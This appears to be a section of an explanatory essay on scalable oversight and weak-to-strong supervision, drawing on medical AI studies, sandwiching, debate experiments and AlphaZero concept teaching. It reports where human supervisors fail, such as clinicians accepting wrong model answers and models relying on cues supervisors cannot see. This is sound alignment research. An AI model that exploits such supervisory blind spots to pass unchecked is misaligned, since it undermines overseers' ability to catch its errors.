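*Are fast labeling methods reliable?* (2020), a study of microscope slides, gives more reason for optimism. Ten pathology experts labeled cells first on their own and then with a computer's suggestions. A network trained on one expert's computer-aided labels could outperform the combined labels of up to nine experts, and systematic errors in the labels did not make the network less accurate. However, the labels were partly the computer's work, so the network wasn't learning from a human supervisor alone.

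Shared mistakes can badly hurt networks trained to classify skin images. In *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), the weak supervisor was a general medical model that labeled images by matching them to short text descriptions. Adding 5,000 of its labels helped a network that had only 10 correct ones but hurt a network that had 50 or more. A second supervisor mislabeled 33.8% of the images, and networks that relied mainly on its labels reached an AUC of only about 0.56. If its mistakes had been random, 5,000 of its labels would have been about as useful as 500 correct ones, by the formula above. The low AUC suggests that many were systematic.

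A student can also perform worse than its teacher. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to find abnormalities on MRI scans of the knee. The student learned from a mixture of radiologists' written reports and another model's predictions. On 58 scans labeled by experts, its AUC was 0.876 and its teacher's was 0.896.

Networks that start from random numbers, as Google's retina network did, can surpass their teachers by averaging away mistakes. They can't do it the way GPT-4 did, because they have no earlier knowledge for the labels to draw out. A fair medical version of the OpenAI experiment would start with a large model that had already learned a great deal about scans and disease.

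Prostate MRI would suit this experiment, but the gap in PI-CAI between the radiologists' AUC of 0.86 and the AI's 0.91 is small. A student model that scored 0.87 would have recovered 20% of the gap, and one that scored 0.90 would have recovered 80%. An AUC measured on 400 scans has a margin of error of about 0.03, so the experiment might not distinguish these two results. Researchers would need many more scans, or labels from less experienced radiologists to widen the gap.

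### Labels from patients

Medical AI can learn from patients as well as doctors. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues used labels from patients to study why Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad. Their work is summarized in slides published by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body. One possible explanation is a cause outside the knee, such as stress. Another is that the standard X-ray grading system, developed decades ago in white British populations, misses something inside the knee.

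Pierson and colleagues trained a network on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict how much pain each patient reported in that knee. They tested it on 11,320 X-rays from other patients. On a 100-point pain scale, Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse on average. The gap fell to 9.7 points when they compared patients with the same grade from a radiologist, and to 6.1 when they compared patients with the same score from the network. The radiologists' grades therefore explained 9% of the gap, and the network's scores explained 43%.

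Radiologists' grade and other standard measurements accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's scores. The rest could reflect what the grades miss, or it could come from a shortcut. Other researchers got networks to "predict" beer drinking from X-rays in the same collection, the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Pierson and colleagues checked for shortcuts and found that the score still predicted pain among patients of the same race, income or education, and that it didn't seem to depend on where patients had enrolled. These checks make a shortcut less likely but can't rule out every one.

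The result also depended on which patients were in the training data. Trained without any Black patients, the network explained only 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grade did, compared with 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse sets.

The study is evidence that the choice of label can limit what a model discovers. Training a network to reproduce radiologists' grades doesn't reward it for detecting signs of pain that the grades leave out. However, the grades are the labels hospitals have on file. The National Academies slides describe X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation as easy to find and those with patients' reports of pain as much harder to find.

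The study doesn't show that a student can surpass its expert teachers, because the network was not trained on the radiologists' grades. Testing this would require training the same network on those grades and measuring how much of the variation in pain between knees it explains. In the study, the grades themselves explained 10% and the original network explained 16%, so a network trained on the grades would recover half the gap if it explained 13%.

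Both percentages are low, so neither the grade nor the network predicts an individual patient's pain well. Under a simulated rule that based eligibility for knee replacement on pain and severity, using the network's scores raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. The study couldn't determine whether those patients would benefit from surgery.

### Supervising with the model's help

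Weak-to-strong training relies on the student model performing well despite its supervisor's mistakes. Another approach is to help the supervisor make fewer mistakes, which Cotra proposes testing by "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than one group of people but worse than experts. The less capable group tries to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who check the results only at the end. A method that works in many such tests might also work where no experts are available to check.

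*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses medical advice as an example. A language model has absorbed a lot of medical research, along with outdated studies and uninformed posts. The challenge would be for people with no medical training to get only good advice from it without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature.

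The experiment used two sets of multiple-choice questions, one from school, university and professional exams and the other about short stories that participants had only five minutes to read. Participants could chat freely with a model that often made mistakes.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
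| Experts, from published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone. Participants learned to ask for individual facts before asking for an answer, and to restart the conversation to see if the model would contradict itself. But each task had only four participants, after the researchers excluded one who beat the model unaided. Seeing the correct answer after each question also helped participants learn which strategies worked, and supervisors of a superhuman system wouldn't have those answers.

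The most troubling result is that when the group's combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they didn't know enough to check them.

Doctors have sometimes gained little from a model's help. In the older studies that Brodeur and colleagues reused, access to GPT-4 improved doctors' scores only slightly.

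*FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of mistakes for research on oversight, includes a more direct test of doctors as supervisors. Practicing clinicians checked GPT-4's long answers to difficult medical exam questions. They could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. For the last 170 questions, the researchers warned them that the answer key marked only 20% of the model's answers correct. One of the two groups still agreed with 54.1% of the answers, compared with 53.7% before the warning. If the 20% rate held for those 170 questions, this group accepted at least 58 answers that the key marked wrong.

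Some of these apparent errors may not be the clinicians' fault. Some of the official answers may be wrong, and the questions assumed American practice, while the clinicians had trained in the United Kingdom. Without a recorded outcome, the researchers can't tell whether the supervising clinician or the answer key was wrong.

In *debate*, another proposed method, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks one. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people improved on their first judgment after a debate, especially if they had started out unsure, but weaker AI judges did not improve. This suggests that experiments with AI judges may underestimate how much debate would help a doctor.

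The results for AI judges are mixed, however. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate gives a weak judge better labels for training a stronger model. It also cites Engels and colleagues, who tested several oversight methods in four games. Debate worked best for a given difference in ability, but every method worked less often as the supervised system got stronger.

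One commenter on Cotra's post doubts that sandwiching will produce a general solution. A business owner who hires a lawyer knows what the contract should achieve but can't judge whether it does, and people have relied on experts this way for centuries without solving the problem. Patients are in much the same position with their doctors.

Cotra is also unsure what to do once a model is better than everyone, because no experts would be left to check the results. Medicine offers a partial answer, since biopsies can be used to check them instead. Specialists could then be the less capable group. They would work with an AI that reads scans better than they do, without seeing the biopsy results, and would succeed if their final answers were at least as accurate as the AI's.

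### Teaching grandmasters what a machine knows

If supervisors could learn what the model knows, they would depend less on its explanations. The retina lessons were an attempt at this, but their cues were too weak to help people much. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar attempt with some of the best chess players in the world.

They started with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without studying human games. For a given position, AlphaZero considers many possible continuations and chooses one. Schut and colleagues recorded the program's internal activity, a long list of numbers, along the continuation it chose and along others it rejected. They then looked for a simple pattern that was consistently stronger in the chosen one. In symbols, they looked for a list of weights *v*, most of them zero, such that

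*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at each step, where *z*⁺ is the activity on the chosen path and *z*⁻ the activity on a rejected path. Each *v* stands for a possible concept, something the chosen plan increases. When a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

Many such patterns would be useless to a person, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped another AI agent learn to play such positions and it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in games between people. In one example, most players would continue attacking the opponent's king, while AlphaZero moves its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board.

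Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on these concepts. After they studied AlphaZero's solutions, their scores on a second test rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. These percentages fit 12 puzzles per test for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean 13 correct answers out of 52 before studying the solutions and 24 after. Luck alone would seldom produce such a large gain. But no one took both tests without studying the solutions in between, so easier puzzles in the second test could explain some of it. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and a proof of concept.

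The result suggests that the best human experts can learn some of the knowledge in a superhuman system. It is less reassuring about supervision, because the study counted an answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's own move. The grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, but someone who has learned to reason like a model may also miss its mistakes.

In chess this matters little, since playing out the game would expose a bad idea. Schut and colleagues (2025) note in the journal version of their paper that checking whether an idea is useful is easier in chess than at the frontiers of medicine. A radiologist who learned a new sign of cancer from a model would have to test it against biopsy results before relying on it.

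### The case for tasks no one practices

Unpracticed tasks are arguably better evidence about supervision, because they resemble what future systems will do. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no person could reliably check. A radiologist is much better placed to check an AI's reading of a prostate scan. Experiments on practiced tasks may therefore make supervision look easier than it will be.

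Burns and colleagues see a related weakness in their own experiment. Their models had learned from text written by people who could do the tasks well, so the knowledge may have been unusually easy to draw out. Knowledge that no person has written down could be harder to draw out. By that reasoning, identifying a person's sex from an image of their retina is a better stand-in for superhuman knowledge than diagnosing cancer.

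Medical AI researchers have also made the argument directly. Banerjee and colleagues, whose networks predicted race from X-rays, consider human oversight "of limited use" for catching the errors this ability could cause. If a diagnostic model detected race and then misdiagnosed every Black patient, radiologists wouldn't notice the pattern, because they don't usually know a patient's race and can't see it on the scan.

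This is right about a radiologist who checks one scan at a time, but a hospital can also record each patient's race and compare how often the model misses cancer in each group, without anyone knowing how the model detects race. The comparison needs only each group's outcomes, just as the doctors in EAGLE needed only an ultrasound to check a prediction they couldn't make themselves. However, somebody has to think of recording the relevant fact. The network that used eye makeup to predict low hemoglobin would have passed a comparison by race, and few hospitals would have thought to record who was wearing makeup.

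Other authors draw lessons about supervision from work that doctors do practice. *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare*, from November 2025, presents medical AI as a real-world case of the difficulty of getting AI to do what people intend. In its example, a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays outperformed the average radiologist on key measures, but researchers later found that models for the same task did much worse at hospitals that hadn't supplied their training data. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI*, from November 2026, questions the assumption that clinicians will catch a language model's mistakes, since the model can sound certain without indicating how confident it is.

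None of these papers compares the two kinds of superhuman result. The conclusion that practiced tasks allow the better test of supervision is an inference from them and from the experiments above. It is compatible with Banerjee and colleagues' warning. Their result shows that a model can use information its supervisor can't see, which is a reason to worry about supervision, but it doesn't measure how well any supervision method works.

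Teaching people an unpracticed task could provide such a measurement. Researchers could collect thousands of answers from people who had taken the Vancouver lesson, train a strong model on those answers with the registered sex hidden, and measure how far its score exceeded the people's 0.66. With the 0.97 of Google's network as the ceiling, a model that scored 0.75 would have recovered 0.09/0.31, or 29%, of the gap.

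Everyone labeling the images would use the same few cues, so most of them would mistake a man with unusually short retinal vessels for a woman. About ten times as many labels would make up for random mistakes, but not for shared ones like this. A student model that copied the labelers would learn their cues and stop at about 0.66. If a student scored much higher, that would be the first good evidence that people can supervise a model on a task they barely understand.
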